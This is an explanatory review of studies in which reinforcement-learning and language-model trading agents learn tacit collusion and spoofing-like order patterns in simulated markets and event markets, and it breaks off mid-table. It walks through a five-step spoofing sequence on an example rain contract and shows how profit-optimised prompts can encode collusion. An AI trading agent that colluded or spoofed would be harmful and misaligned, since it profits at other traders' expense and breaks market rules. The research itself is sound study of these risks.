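# Reinforcement-learning trading agents that learn tacit collusion and spoofing, and what this means for language-model bots in event markets

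## What are tacit collusion, spoofing and event markets, and how does a trading agent learn?

Tacit collusion and spoofing are two ways of making money in a market at other traders' expense. Competitors collude tacitly when, without any agreement, each avoids undercutting the others because they would retaliate. A trader spoofs by placing orders it plans to cancel, to mislead others about how much buying or selling there is. Economists and lawmakers developed both ideas with human traders in mind, but in simulations, programs trained only to earn profit have learned each one by trial and error.

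Event markets, where people trade contracts on elections, ball games and the weather, raise the question of whether this could happen with real money. The two largest, Kalshi and Polymarket, already admit automated traders, as *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) points out. Some of those traders are language-model bots, programs that use a large language model to decide what to trade.

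### Event contracts and where they trade

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose a Yes share in "it will rain in Chicago on Friday" costs 40 cents. The buyer gains 60 cents if it rains and loses 40 if it doesn't, so they break even on average if the chance of rain is 40%. Traders therefore read the price as a probability. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% expects to make 10 cents a share by buying, and their buying pushes the price up.

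Combined monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months*. These figures count each contract at its potential $1 payout, so a 40-cent share adds a full dollar. Sports, politics and cryptocurrency make up about nine-tenths of the trading on both venues. The rest is spread across all other topics, from city temperatures to the words a politician will use in a speech, and one would expect to find thin markets there.

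Thinness is easiest to see in an order book, the public list of unfilled offers to buy and sell. Here is an invented one for the rain contract:

| | Price per Yes share | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to sell | 45 cents | 150 |
| | 42 cents | 100 |
| Offers to buy (bids) | 38 cents | 200 |
| | 37 cents | 300 |

Each line is a limit order, which is an offer to trade at a stated price or better. It stays on the book until someone accepts it or its owner cancels it. Cancelling is usually free. A market order trades immediately at whatever prices are on the book. The spread is the gap between the lowest selling price and the highest buying price, here 4 cents. A market maker posts offers to both buy and sell, hoping to buy at 38 cents, sell at 42 and keep the difference.

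Depth is the quantity resting near the current price. A market order for 200 Yes shares would take all 100 at 42 cents and another 100 at 45, so the buyer would pay 43.5 cents on average and leave the best selling price 3 cents higher. With 10,000 shares on offer at 42, the same order would not move the price. Some traders watch the volume imbalance, which is the quantity at the best buying price minus the quantity at the best selling price, divided by their sum. In this order book it is (200 − 100)/300, or about 0.33. A positive imbalance may mean there are more buyers than sellers.

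A venue can also do without an order book and let a formula quote the prices. The usual choice is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR, which Begin and colleagues used for their experiments with language-model traders. The formula keeps count of the Yes shares and No shares it has sold, q₁ and q₂, and computes

Cost(q) = b · ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)).

A buyer pays the difference between the cost after the purchase and the cost before it. The current price of a Yes share is e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)), so the Yes and No prices always add up to one dollar.

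The number b sets the market's depth. Begin and colleagues used b = 100. At that setting, someone who buys 50 Yes shares at a starting price of 40 cents pays $23.07, about 46 cents each, and drives the price to 52 cents. With b = 1,000, the same shares cost $20.30 and the price ends just above 41 cents. A deeper market exposes its sponsor to a larger possible loss. If trading opens at even odds, the sponsor can lose at most b · ln 2, which is $69 at b = 100 and $693 at b = 1,000. Traders in an LMSR market leave no resting orders, so they have nothing to cancel and no spread of their own to maintain. Results from such a market may therefore not hold on an order-book exchange.

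### Tacit collusion

A high price does not prove collusion. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an older simulation by the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak. Its learning sellers restricted their output, which raised prices, even when they had no memory of their rivals' past actions and cared only about the current period. Such sellers cannot punish rivals or be deterred by the threat of punishment. Yet they restricted output even more than the far-sighted sellers did, so it is more likely that they failed to learn what was good for them than that they colluded.

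Economists therefore define collusion by strategy, meaning what each competitor would do if another stopped cooperating. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, give the example of two sellers who both charge 1.81 until one of them drops to 1.63. The high price is enforced if the other seller would then lower its price too, and the resulting loss of business would make the first seller's cut unprofitable. If the other would stay at 1.81 and the cut would be profitable, the price isn't enforced, however high it is. Tran and Yu count any response that makes the cut unprofitable, so even a program that blindly copies its rival's last price can enforce a high price.

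Many studies nevertheless report a collusion index, which measures where an outcome falls between the competitive outcome (0) and the outcome that maximises joint profit (1). In the competitive, or Nash, outcome, no participant can gain by changing only its own action in the current period. The index does not measure enforcement.

To see when the threat of retaliation works, take two market makers who both quote a wide spread on a thinly traded contract. Each makes a daily profit of W while both keep their spreads wide. If one quotes a narrower spread for a day, it takes most of the trade and earns U that day. Suppose the other responds by competing forever from the next day on, which leaves each with C per day, where U > W > C. Let δ, the discount factor, be today's value of a dollar that arrives tomorrow.

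Holding back forever is worth W + δW + δ²W + …, which adds up to W/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth U today plus δC/(1 − δ) for all the days after. Restraint pays at least as well when

W/(1 − δ) ≥ U + δC/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives the condition

δ ≥ (U − W)/(U − C).

Suppose W = $10, U = $16 and C = $4. Undercutting gains $6 once and loses $6 on every later day, and the threshold for δ is 6/12 = 0.5. A market maker with δ = 0.9 earns $100 from restraint and 16 + 36 = $52 from undercutting, so it does not undercut. At δ = 0.4, it earns $16.67 from restraint and $18.67 from undercutting, so it undercuts. δ depends on the chance that the game continues as well as on patience. If the contract might resolve tomorrow, future profits count for less and the threat of losing them is weaker.

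Tran and Yu calculate the same threshold for the Kyle market. In this standard model, traders with private information hide among random traders, and a market maker sets the price based on total orders. "Undercutting" here means trading more aggressively than the other informed traders. With two informed traders, the profits C, W and U are in the ratio 64:72:81, so the threshold is 9/17, or about 0.529. With three, it rises to about 0.571.

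The condition assumes that everyone can see a deviation. On an order book, a narrower quote is visible, though usually anonymous. In the Kyle market, a trader sees only the total order flow. For a typical value of the asset, one cheating trader out of two shifts that total by roughly a quarter of the random noise's standard deviation, so a rule that retaliates against suspicious totals will often punish an innocent rival. The condition also doesn't establish whether two programs would ever discover such an arrangement. The punishment need not last forever, and the price wars that Calvano and colleagues observed were temporary.

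### Spoofing

Congress banned spoofing on US futures and swaps exchanges in 2010. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited transactions* section defines it as placing an order to buy or sell "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

Whether a cancelled order counts as spoofing depends mostly on the trader's intent, because honest traders routinely cancel orders too. A market maker who hears a new weather forecast will pull its old quotes before someone trades against them. Under the CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator that also oversees Kalshi, reckless trading is not spoofing, and neither is cancelling an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade. However, a single instance can be enough, and a partial fill does not automatically clear the trader. One of the guidance's examples of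 spoofing is placing or cancelling several orders to create a false appearance of depth. Whether a program can intend anything is legally disputed, so "spoofing-like" is the safer description for an algorithm with no clear intent.

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, sets out a typical sequence in five steps for a simulated stock market. Applied to the rain contract, with invented numbers, it runs like this:

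1. The trader buys 100 Yes shares at 42 cents.
2. It places bids for 1,000 more at 37 cents, just under the best bid of 38.
3. Other traders take the pile of bids for real demand and start to outbid one another.
4. As the best bid climbs to 46 cents, the trader keeps moving its own bids up to stay close behind. An exchange fills the highest bid first, so the others' orders shield the trader's from execution.
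5. The trader sells its 100 shares at 46 cents and cancels the remaining bids.

The profit is $4. It comes from whoever bought at 46 cents, although the chance of rain has not changed.

No step in this sequence is improper by itself. Byrd rearranges eight actions to show how much their order matters. A purchase, three bids, a sale and three cancellations, in that order, look like spoofing. The same actions don't look like spoofing in the order bid, cancel, sell, bid, bid, buy, cancel, cancel, because no bids are standing when the sale takes place. An agent can therefore drift into the pattern using only ordinary trading actions.

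### How a trading agent learns

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward (here, profit) and gradually favours the actions that brought more of it. Most of the collusion experiments use a simple version called Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one row for each situation it can recognise and one column for each action. Every entry, Q(s, a), estimates the long-run reward of taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

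new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [profit + δ · best Q in the next situation].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the latest experience shifts the old estimate.

The two market makers illustrate the update, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. The agent's situation is the pair of spreads quoted yesterday, both wide. Its table values staying wide at 85 and narrowing at 90, so it narrows and earns $16. The best entry for the resulting situation is only 40, because on earlier visits the rival answered with narrow spreads and profits fell to $4 a day. The bracket comes to 16 + 0.9 × 40 = 52, and the corrected entry for narrowing is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 52 = 86.2, which still beats 85. If the same thing happens again, the entry drops to about 82.8 and the agent stays wide from then on. It has learned to avoid an action that brings retaliation, though it has no concept of a rival. If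 δ were zero, it would have compared only the immediate profits, $16 for narrowing and $10 for staying wide, and would never have learned this.

An agent that always picked the action with the highest entry would never find out about the others, so it must sometimes explore. Under the most common scheme, it takes the best-looking action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from all the actions. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the table converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and α shrinks at a suitable rate. The proof assumes that the rules of the environment stay fixed, which isn't true when a rival is also learning. No general guarantee covers that case, so researchers have to run the agents to see what they learn. Each step corrects only one entry, so the agents of Calvano and colleagues typically needed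 hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle into stable behavior.

A language model has no such table and instead assigns probabilities to possible answers. Policy-gradient training shifts those probabilities by adjusting the model's internal weights. In Tran and Yu's version, the model reads a description of the market and replies with a price or an order. The trainer runs eight sessions with the same random draws, credits each answer with the discounted profit from that period onwards, and subtracts the group's average. Answers that beat the average become more likely and the rest become less likely. Suppose the answers in a group of four earned 10, 10, 10 and 16. The average is 11.5, so the last answer scores +4.5 and each of the others scores −1.5. If all four had earned 10, every score would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. The model also can't learn from an answer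 it never gives, whereas a Q-learner that explores at random will eventually try every action in its list.

Most people who run a language-model bot prompt an existing model rather than train one this way. Tran and Yu, for example, told their prompted traders to maximise total profit and showed each one the last 30 periods and a note it had written to itself. Such a bot's weights stay fixed, so it can adapt only by reading its own record. Training a model on trading profit changes its weights, so it brings the habits it has learned into a new market, before it has any record there to read.

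A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and optimise the prompt for profit, trying many wordings and keeping whichever earned the most. The developer could keep an instruction such as "match the narrowest spread on the book but never go below it" because it made money, without having thought about collusion.

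## How do Q-learning sellers reach high prices without communicating?

In the standard demonstration, Calvano and colleagues put two Q-learning sellers in a simulated market and let them set prices until their behaviour stopped changing. The sellers could not exchange messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate or explained how the market worked. They still captured about 85% of the extra profit a cartel could have made. Other economists have since found high prices in simulations where collusion is impossible, and they disagree about whether the original sellers colluded or just learned badly.

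### The pricing game

Each seller offers its own version of a product that costs 1 to supply. Every period both choose a price at the same moment, and customers buy from one, from the other or not at all. The first seller's share of the customers is

e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / [e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and μ = 1/4 measures how attached customers are to one version. A lower price wins customers from the rival, though never all of them. The competitive price is about 1.47, and a cartel would charge about 1.92.

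The programs pick from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. If both charge the tenth price, about 1.78, each earns 0.322 per potential customer, compared with 0.223 at the competitive price and 0.337 at the cartel price. The collusion index is therefore 0.87. Either seller could earn about 10% more for one period by cutting its price to 1.62.

Each program remembers only the last pair of prices. With 15 possible prices per seller, there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations, and the program's table has an entry for each price in each situation, or 3,375 in total. Each entry starts at the long-run profit that the price would bring against a rival choosing at random. The discount factor δ is 0.95.

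At first the programs choose prices entirely at random. In period t, the chance of a random price is e^(−βt), where β controls how fast exploration fades. The main set of 1,000 sessions used β = 0.000004 and a learning rate α of 0.15. With that β, the chance of a random price falls to 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million, and random choice alone reaches each entry about 20 times on average. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of α and β in all.

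A session ended when neither program's preferred price in any of the 225 situations had changed for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all sessions met this condition, after about 400,000 periods when the programs explored little and several million when they explored a lot.

### Where prices settled

The collusion index averaged 0.85 in the main sessions and stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across the combinations of α and β. In 28% of the main sessions, both sellers settled on the same constant price, and in another 37%, each settled on a different constant price. In the rest, prices cycled, mostly between two pairs of prices.

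Calvano and colleagues also tested cases where the threat of retaliation was weak or absent. Without memory, profits were only slightly above the competitive level. With δ = 0.35, the index was 0.16, of which the coarse list of prices could explain 0.12. These learners could evidently find the competitive price when it was the only sensible one, unlike the short-sighted sellers in Waltman and Kaymak's older simulation.

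Profits fell gradually as sellers were added. The index was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Part of the drop may reflect poorer learning, because each table grew to about 50,000 entries with three sellers and more than 750,000 with four, while the amount of exploration stayed the same. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers explore more, the index rose to about 0.75.

Collusion weakened more when one seller entered and left the market at random. The index fell below 0.6, retaliation was mild, and undercutting was profitable in a sizable share of cases.

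Werner (2025) ran market experiments to compare human sellers with self-learning algorithms in the same environment. In two-seller markets, prices rose or stayed level as algorithms replaced people. In three-seller markets, algorithms weakened competition only if most sellers used one and the human sellers were inexperienced.

### What a forced price cut reveals

To find out why neither seller undercuts the other, Calvano and colleagues waited until a session had settled, then forced one program to lower its price for a single period. That program then went back to following its own table. The other program could respond throughout.

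The other seller dropped its price from 1.78 to about 1.54 in the next period, almost regardless of the size of the forced cut. The seller that had made the cut also priced low in that period, on average just above its rival. Both then raised their prices back, usually within five to seven periods. More than 95% of the forced cuts lost money, and the typical loss was 3–4% of discounted profits. At δ = 0.95, a steady profit is worth 20 times one period's profit, so even a 3% loss means the price war cost far more than the tenth of a period's profit that the cut brought in.

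The programs don't need to send messages, because the only information they use to set prices is last period's prices. After a price cut, both programs' tables give a low price as the next choice. Each program learned this response while its rival was also pricing low in that situation, which makes a low price a good reply. Both programs then raise their prices back up step by step, following their tables.

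In 92% of sessions, the programs returned to their usual prices from every one of the 225 possible pairs of prices. Random exploration during training probably contributed to this recovery. It kept producing price cuts that disrupted whatever arrangement the programs had reached, and two programs that never returned to their usual prices after a cut would have spent much of their training in a price war.

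This response matters more than the price level because it determines how long the high price can last. If each program is overlooking an easy profit, a competitor with better software can undercut it and take its customers, and its owner has good reason to replace it. Better software gains little if undercutting brings a costly price war. In about half of the main sessions, each program's strategy was an exact best reply to the other's, and on average the programs fell short of the best possible profit by only 0.2%. Tran and Yu later built a paired version of the forced-cut test for language-model agents.

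Epivent and Lambin (2022), in *On Algorithmic Collusion and Reward-Punishment Schemes*, found that the programs also punish a rival for *raising* its price. This is odd, because a seller that raises its price loses customers to the other, so there is nothing to deter. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, their reply to several critics, accept the finding and call it puzzling. They point out that textbook punishment strategies also react to price departures in either direction.

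The finding weakens the idea that the programs understand the purpose of punishment. They may just have learned to price low after any unfamiliar pair of prices. But a price cut is unprofitable either way, so the high price still counts as enforced under Tran and Yu's definition.

### High prices without any threat

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, changed what a program learns from each period. An ordinary Q-learner corrects only the entry for the price it charged. Their alternative also calculates what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and corrects those entries.

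Price competition is stronger in their market than in that of Calvano and colleagues, because the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Sellers who charge the same price split the customers equally. Supplying the product costs 2, customers will pay up to 10, and the highest competitive price on the list is 2.13. In the basic version, the sellers have no memory and care only about the current period, so the threat of retaliation can't keep prices high.

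The ordinary learners nevertheless settled at a median price of 8.34, and none of the 100 runs ended below 5.06. All the learners that updated every price reached 2.13 in just over 100 periods.

The ordinary learners got stuck because their estimates went out of date. Asker and colleagues started every entry between 10 and 20, which is more than a seller can earn at any price, so that trying a price would lower its entry and the program would move on to the next. Suppose one seller tries 7.90 while its rival charges 5. It sells nothing, and if its entry for 7.90 started at 15, with α = 0.1 that entry drops below 3 after 16 such periods. Later both sellers happen to charge 8 and earn 3 each. If every other entry has fallen below 3 by then, neither program will ever try another price. A seller that switched to 7.90 would now earn 5.90, but its entry for that price still reflects the periods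 when the rival charged 5.

With more sellers, a lasting tie at a high price is less likely. The share of runs that ended above the competitive price fell from 100% with two sellers to 71.5% with three, 19.9% with four and 0.1% with ten.

To calculate what every price would have earned, a learner must know the rival's price and how customers respond, but much less knowledge also helps. When Asker and colleagues gave the ordinary learner only the rule that a seller never sells more by raising its price, final prices in the basic two-seller market ranged from 2.03 to 3.84.

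They then gave the sellers a one-period memory and a discount factor of 0.95, so that retaliation could work. The median final prices were:

| | Corrects only the price charged | Corrects every price |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, current profit only | 8.34 | 2.13 |
| One-period memory, δ = 0.95 | 10.00 | 6.25 |

Better-informed sellers still charged well above the competitive price once they had a memory and gave weight to future profits. This seems to support Calvano and colleagues, with two complications. First, ordinary learners that had a memory but gave no weight to future profits already reached a median price of 8.75, so most of the gap between the competitive price and 10 did not depend on a threat of retaliation. Second, even the better-informed learner can calculate only the immediate profit from a price it did not charge. Its estimate of what would happen afterwards may rest on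 random starting values or a few old experiments, and can deter a price cut even if the rival would not have retaliated.

### Does the way a program explores explain the difference?

In their 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues attributed much of the result to the inflated starting entries. They compared two ways of exploring in a market like that of Asker and colleagues, with a cost of 1 and a maximum price of 2. One group of programs started with inflated entries and always chose the price with the highest entry. The other started with neutral entries and explored at random, as in the 2020 experiment.

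Without memory, the programs with inflated entries again settled far above cost, while the random explorers almost always ended at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. With a one-period memory, the random explorers charged competitive prices when δ was low and earned more than 80% of monopoly profits when it was high. The programs with inflated entries charged high prices even when δ was close to zero. Forced price cuts set off retaliation among random explorers with a high δ, but not among programs with inflated entries that lacked memory or had a δ close to zero.

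This is good evidence that Q-learners can arrive at a high price in two different ways, and that the 2020 programs were not just stuck. The critics still have a fair point that the result is fragile. Asker and colleagues also added random exploration to their memoryless learners. More exploration lowered prices, but even at the highest setting the median was 4.15, about twice the competitive price. They kept the inflated starting entries and stopped the exploration after 10,000 periods, which may be why prices did not fall to the competitive level.

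*Adaptive algorithms and collusion via coupling* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains how a program can keep returning to a mistake. As Calvano and colleagues describe it, the paper reduces the problem to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects and defecting always earns more. The Q-learners had no memory, so they should have learned to defect. With little random exploration, however, they could alternate between the two actions indefinitely. This can happen because each program updates its estimate of only one action's value at a time, and the estimate for defecting changes faster than the one for cooperating. The two estimates can then move together, nearly equal, while the program switches between actions. When the programs explored more or started from neutral estimates, they learned to defect.

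In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) varied how much exploration remained at the end of training, setting it at 0.1%, 1% or 10% of choices. Their sellers chose quantities instead of prices and could remember one period. Sellers that explored more thoroughly cooperated less. The paper also shows, in a simpler model without memory, that programs can get stuck cooperating if exploration fades too quickly. This happens when cooperation looks better at some point and the programs stop exploring before they can correct that estimate.

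This seems to contradict the 2020 experiment, where profits tended to be higher with extensive exploration. Exploration there eventually faded to almost nothing, so each program could finish training against a steady rival. A seller that keeps choosing randomly 10% of the time is much less predictable, which could explain some of the difference. The cooperation rate that Abada and colleagues report also measures outcomes, so it does not by itself show whether rivals would have retaliated against a seller that undercut them.

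### Do other learning algorithms collude?

Abada and colleagues also tried replacing Q-learning with three other methods. Two of them, Reinforce and Exp3, adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The third was an actor-critic method, in which one neural network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. The apparent collusion disappeared. The actor-critic program also consistently outperformed Q-learning, so a firm whose seller used Q-learning would have had a reason to switch.

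Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024), in *Algorithmic collusion in dynamic pricing with deep reinforcement learning*, likewise found that programs built on neural networks settled on prices closer to the competitive level than table-based Q-learners did. But Calvano and colleagues cite work by Frick in which actor-critic sellers learned to collude, with real retaliation, much faster than Q-learners. Whether a program uses a table or a network therefore doesn't by itself determine whether it colludes. These results are also weak evidence about language-model sellers, which know a good deal about markets before they set their first price.

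Q-learning sellers can still collude in unpredictable markets, even though a rival's price cut there could be a response to its costs and not an attempt to take customers. In the 2020 experiment, random swings in overall demand lowered the index from 0.85 to between 0.70 and 0.80, depending on the size of the swings. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) had Q-learning sellers take turns setting prices. They learned collusive strategies when they had few prices to choose from, and as the number of prices grew, they moved increasingly towards price cycles above the competitive level. Ballestero (March 2026) added random costs to Klein's model, and the sellers still colluded.

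### Would real firms get that far?

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, accept that Q-learners can find collusive strategies but doubt that this could happen between independent firms. They examined how the algorithm works and tested it against a different pricing rule. They object, among other things, that the programs learn to collude only on timescales that are irrelevant to what the firm wants to maximise.

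In the 2020 experiment, the programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, profits after the first 100 periods make up only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of the present value of a steady profit. A firm that discounted the future at that rate would hardly care what its software eventually learned. If a period is only a few minutes long, δ should be much closer to 1, but learning would still take several years. Trading programs can act far more often, which is one reason researchers have also tried Q-learning in financial markets.

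A firm could instead train its program in a simulation first. Calvano and colleagues tested how well such training carries over by pairing programs that had learned against different rivals. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Pre-trained sellers would therefore not collude with a new rival at first, though they might learn to fairly quickly.

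Den Boer and colleagues also object that the simulations assume a lot of coordination. The competitors start at the same moment and use the same algorithm, settings and list of prices. They keep using that algorithm even though the first alternative pricing rule the critics considered does better. The critics argue that firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to align their software this closely.

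This is hard to reconcile with the finding that a cleverer opponent could gain little against the 2020 programs, but that finding applies only after training has finished. Calvano and colleagues left open whether a rival could exploit a program that is still learning. They also acknowledged that programs of the same type may coordinate more easily.

The critics have a stronger case that this would not happen in practice than that it cannot happen at all. In the forced price cuts, retaliation made undercutting unprofitable, and in the 2023 comparison, the programs did not retaliate when doing so would not benefit them. But all these results depend on the developer's choices, such as how the program explores and what it learns from prices it did not charge. Den Boer and colleagues conclude that competition authorities have no reason yet to be especially suspicious of pricing algorithms, except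 where firms use them to carry out a cartel or write collusion into the code.

### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017 and detailed price records exist. Because they did not know which stations had bought the software, or when, they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices, such as how often it changed them and how fast it reacted to competitors.

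They then compared margins, the gap between a station's selling price and its costs, before and after the inferred date. Margins rose at stations that had local competitors but not at local monopolies. Where two stations shared a market, margins rose only if both had adopted. Asker and colleagues, citing a 2020 draft of the study, report an increase of up to 38%.

This pattern fits reduced competition better than improved demand prediction, which should have helped monopolies too. However, some stations may have changed their pricing abruptly for other reasons, and some adopters may have shown no clear break. Stations also chose whether to adopt, so adopters may have differed in ways that affected their margins. Assad and colleagues tried to correct for this by using adoption decisions across a station's whole brand, which are less likely to reflect conditions at any one station.

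Researchers cannot tell from the price records whether the software was a Q-learner, another learning program or a set of hand-written rules. As Calvano and colleagues note, field studies of this kind typically cannot identify what keeps prices high. A researcher can make a simulated seller undercut its rival, but cannot make a real petrol station do so.

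## Do Q-learning agents also collude in financial markets?

In simulations, Q-learning traders earn more than they would under competition. Whether they collude depends largely on how well each trader can tell from the price that another has traded too much. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that their traders retaliated when there was very little random trading. When there was more, the traders didn't react to each other, but profits stayed high because they had all made the same mistake.

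### Holding back in a Kyle market

An informed trader in a Kyle market competes less hard by trading less on what it knows, much as a seller does by charging more. The trader's orders push the price towards the asset's true value, which reduces the profit on every unit, including those that other informed traders buy.

Suppose an asset is worth $10 on average, and two traders learn that today it is worth $11. The market maker can't tell their orders from random ones, so it raises the price by about 47 cents for each unit of total buying. (It breaks even with this rule if the traders compete, and if the asset's value and the random orders each have a standard deviation of 1.) With λ = 0.471 and orders x₁ and x₂, the first trader expects to earn

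x₁ · [1 − λ(x₁ + x₂)].

A trader's best order against a given x₂ is (1 − λx₂)/(2λ). If both traders choose this way, each buys 1/(3λ), or 0.71 units. A cartel would have each buy 1/(4λ), or 0.53 units, to maximise their combined profit. But a trader that expects its partner to stick to 0.53 does best by buying 0.80.

| | First trader buys | Second trader buys | Average price | First trader earns | Second trader earns |
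|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 0.71 | 0.71 | $10.67 | $0.236 | $0.236 |
| Cartel | 0.53 | 0.53 | $10.50 | $0.265 | $0.265 |
| First trader cheats | 0.80 | 0.53 | $10.63 | $0.298 | $0.199 |

Relative to the competitive profit, a trader earns 9/8 as much in the cartel and 81/64 as much by cheating on it. Tran and Yu's threshold of 9/17 for the discount factor follows from these ratios. The threshold understates how patient traders must be to sustain the cartel, because it holds the price rule fixed. A market maker that knew the traders were holding back would infer more from each order and raise λ to 0.5. The cartel would then earn only 6% more than competing traders, instead of 12.5%.

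The calculation also assumes that the traders can see each other's orders, whereas in a Kyle market they have to judge from the price. They can still use what economists call a price-trigger strategy, in which they hold back while the price stays near the level that restraint would produce, and trade competitively for a while after it moves too far. With as much random trading as in the example, though, the price would often move too far even when nobody had cheated.

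### Q-learners in a nearly noiseless market

Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with two Q-learners. The market also includes random traders and a market maker, as in a standard Kyle market. In each period they trade a new asset, much like an option about to expire. The Q-learners know its value in advance, and everyone else learns it at the end of the period.

The main addition is a group of investors who ignore news. They buy when the price is below the asset's average value and sell when it is above, so they often take the other side of the informed traders' orders. The market maker tries to keep its position small and its price accurate. A number ξ measures how strongly these investors respond to the price. In the main experiments ξ is 500, and their demand largely determines the price, which moves by about 1/500 per unit ordered. The fixed-rule arithmetic above therefore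 applies almost exactly. For an asset worth one unit more than average, a competing trader would buy about 167 units and a cartel member 125.

Each learner's state consists of the current value, the previous value and the previous price, which gives 3,100 possible states. In each state, the learner chooses among 15 order sizes, from slightly below the cartel order to slightly above the competitive one, so its Q-table has 46,500 entries. The learning rate α is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.95. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions, and each session ran until no learner had changed its strategy for a million periods. This took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

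When there was very little random trading (a standard deviation of 0.1 units), the collusion index averaged about 0.75. Profits were roughly 10% above the competitive level, compared with a maximum of 12.5% for a perfect cartel.

The index alone is weak evidence of collusion. Profit changes slowly near the cartel order, so two traders that settled exactly halfway between the competitive and cartel orders would score 0.75. Two that picked randomly from the 15 order sizes would average about 0.68. Better evidence is that the index fell to zero when Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from the learners' view. The learners could find the competitive outcome, and they moved away from it only when they could monitor each other.

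Forced deviations support the same conclusion. When Dou and colleagues made one trader order more for a single period, it profited and the other lost money. In the next period both traded more aggressively and earned less than usual. The researchers also disturbed the price with an unexpected random order. A disturbance of 0.25% of a trader's usual order got no response on average, but disturbances of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off about the same burst of aggressive trading, which had mostly faded a period later. A price trigger works this way, and it also punishes traders who have done nothing wrong. Numerical checks suggested that no small change in strategy would have been more profitable, so the restraint was at least approximately enforced.

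The learners reached this arrangement without reasoning about each other:

1. Early in training, rivals choose at random, and large orders earn the most. Both learners come to favour them.
2. As exploration fades, both trade aggressively at the same time. Profits drop, and so do the table entries for large orders.
3. In situations where the last price moved only moderately, the entries for large orders eventually fall below those for small ones. Both learners switch to small orders there.
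4. Small orders produce another moderate price, which brings the learners back to the same kind of situation. Their profits rise, and the entries for small orders rise with them.
5. After a large price movement, aggressive trading still looks best. This leftover habit acts as the punishment.

### Learning bias when noise is high

Dou and colleagues then varied the amount of random trading. As noise increased, the index fell and then rose again. Retaliation dominated when the standard deviation of random orders was no more than about 2.7 units, which is less than 2% of the 167-unit competitive order. Above about 20 units, or 12% of that order, nearly every session ended without retaliation. In a standard Kyle market with two informed traders, random orders are larger than either trader's own orders, so by this measure the conditions for retaliation are very narrow.

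At a standard deviation of 100 units, a trader forced to place a larger order profited at its rival's expense, and the rival did not respond. The first trader then returned to its smaller order, although the larger one had earned more.

The explanation is how a Q-learner responds to bad luck. Suppose a large order earns 12 on average and a small one earns 10. Random trading moves the profit on the large order up or down by 40, but moves the profit on the small one by only 10. Both Q-table entries start at the correct averages, and the learning rate α is 0.1.

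If the large order has a lucky period, it earns 52 and its entry rises to 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 52 = 16. The learner keeps choosing it, and later results tend to pull the entry back towards 12. If the large order instead has an unlucky period, it loses 28 and its entry falls to 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 28 = 8. The small order now looks better, so the learner switches. The mistaken 8 stays in the table because the learner updates an order's entry only when it chooses that order.

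Bad luck can also lower the small order's entry, but only three unlucky periods in a row would bring it below 8. The learner therefore places small orders most of the time, as a risk-averse trader would. When both traders make this mistake, neither moves the price very far, and each profits from the other's small orders.

Random exploration can fail to correct the error, even though it selected each order size about 1.3 million times. With α at 0.01, an entry is almost entirely an average of its last 460 updates, so a run of bad luck late in training can outweigh everything the learner found earlier.

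The two kinds of restraint also respond differently to patience. Raising the discount factor from 0.05 to 0.95 increased the index when noise was low, as one would expect if fear of future punishment matters, but made little difference when noise was high. Adding traders, up to nine, reduced the index in both cases, though when noise was low the decline began only at four traders.

Retaliation also disappeared when the investors who ignore news were scarce. Dou and colleagues prove that a price trigger can't work then, however little random trading there is. The market maker concentrates on inferring the news from total orders, so informed traders have to keep their orders small enough to hide among the random ones. In the earlier example, halving the random orders would also halve the traders' best orders, leaving the price just as hard to interpret. With ξ at 5, the learners did not retaliate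 at either noise level, and learning bias kept profits up.

*Better software can break this kind of restraint.* In a March 2025 draft, Dou and colleagues gave the two traders different learning rates in the high-noise market. A lower α learns more slowly but averages over more experience. The index for each trader's own profit came out as follows:

| First trader's α | Second trader's α | First trader's index | Second trader's index |
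|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
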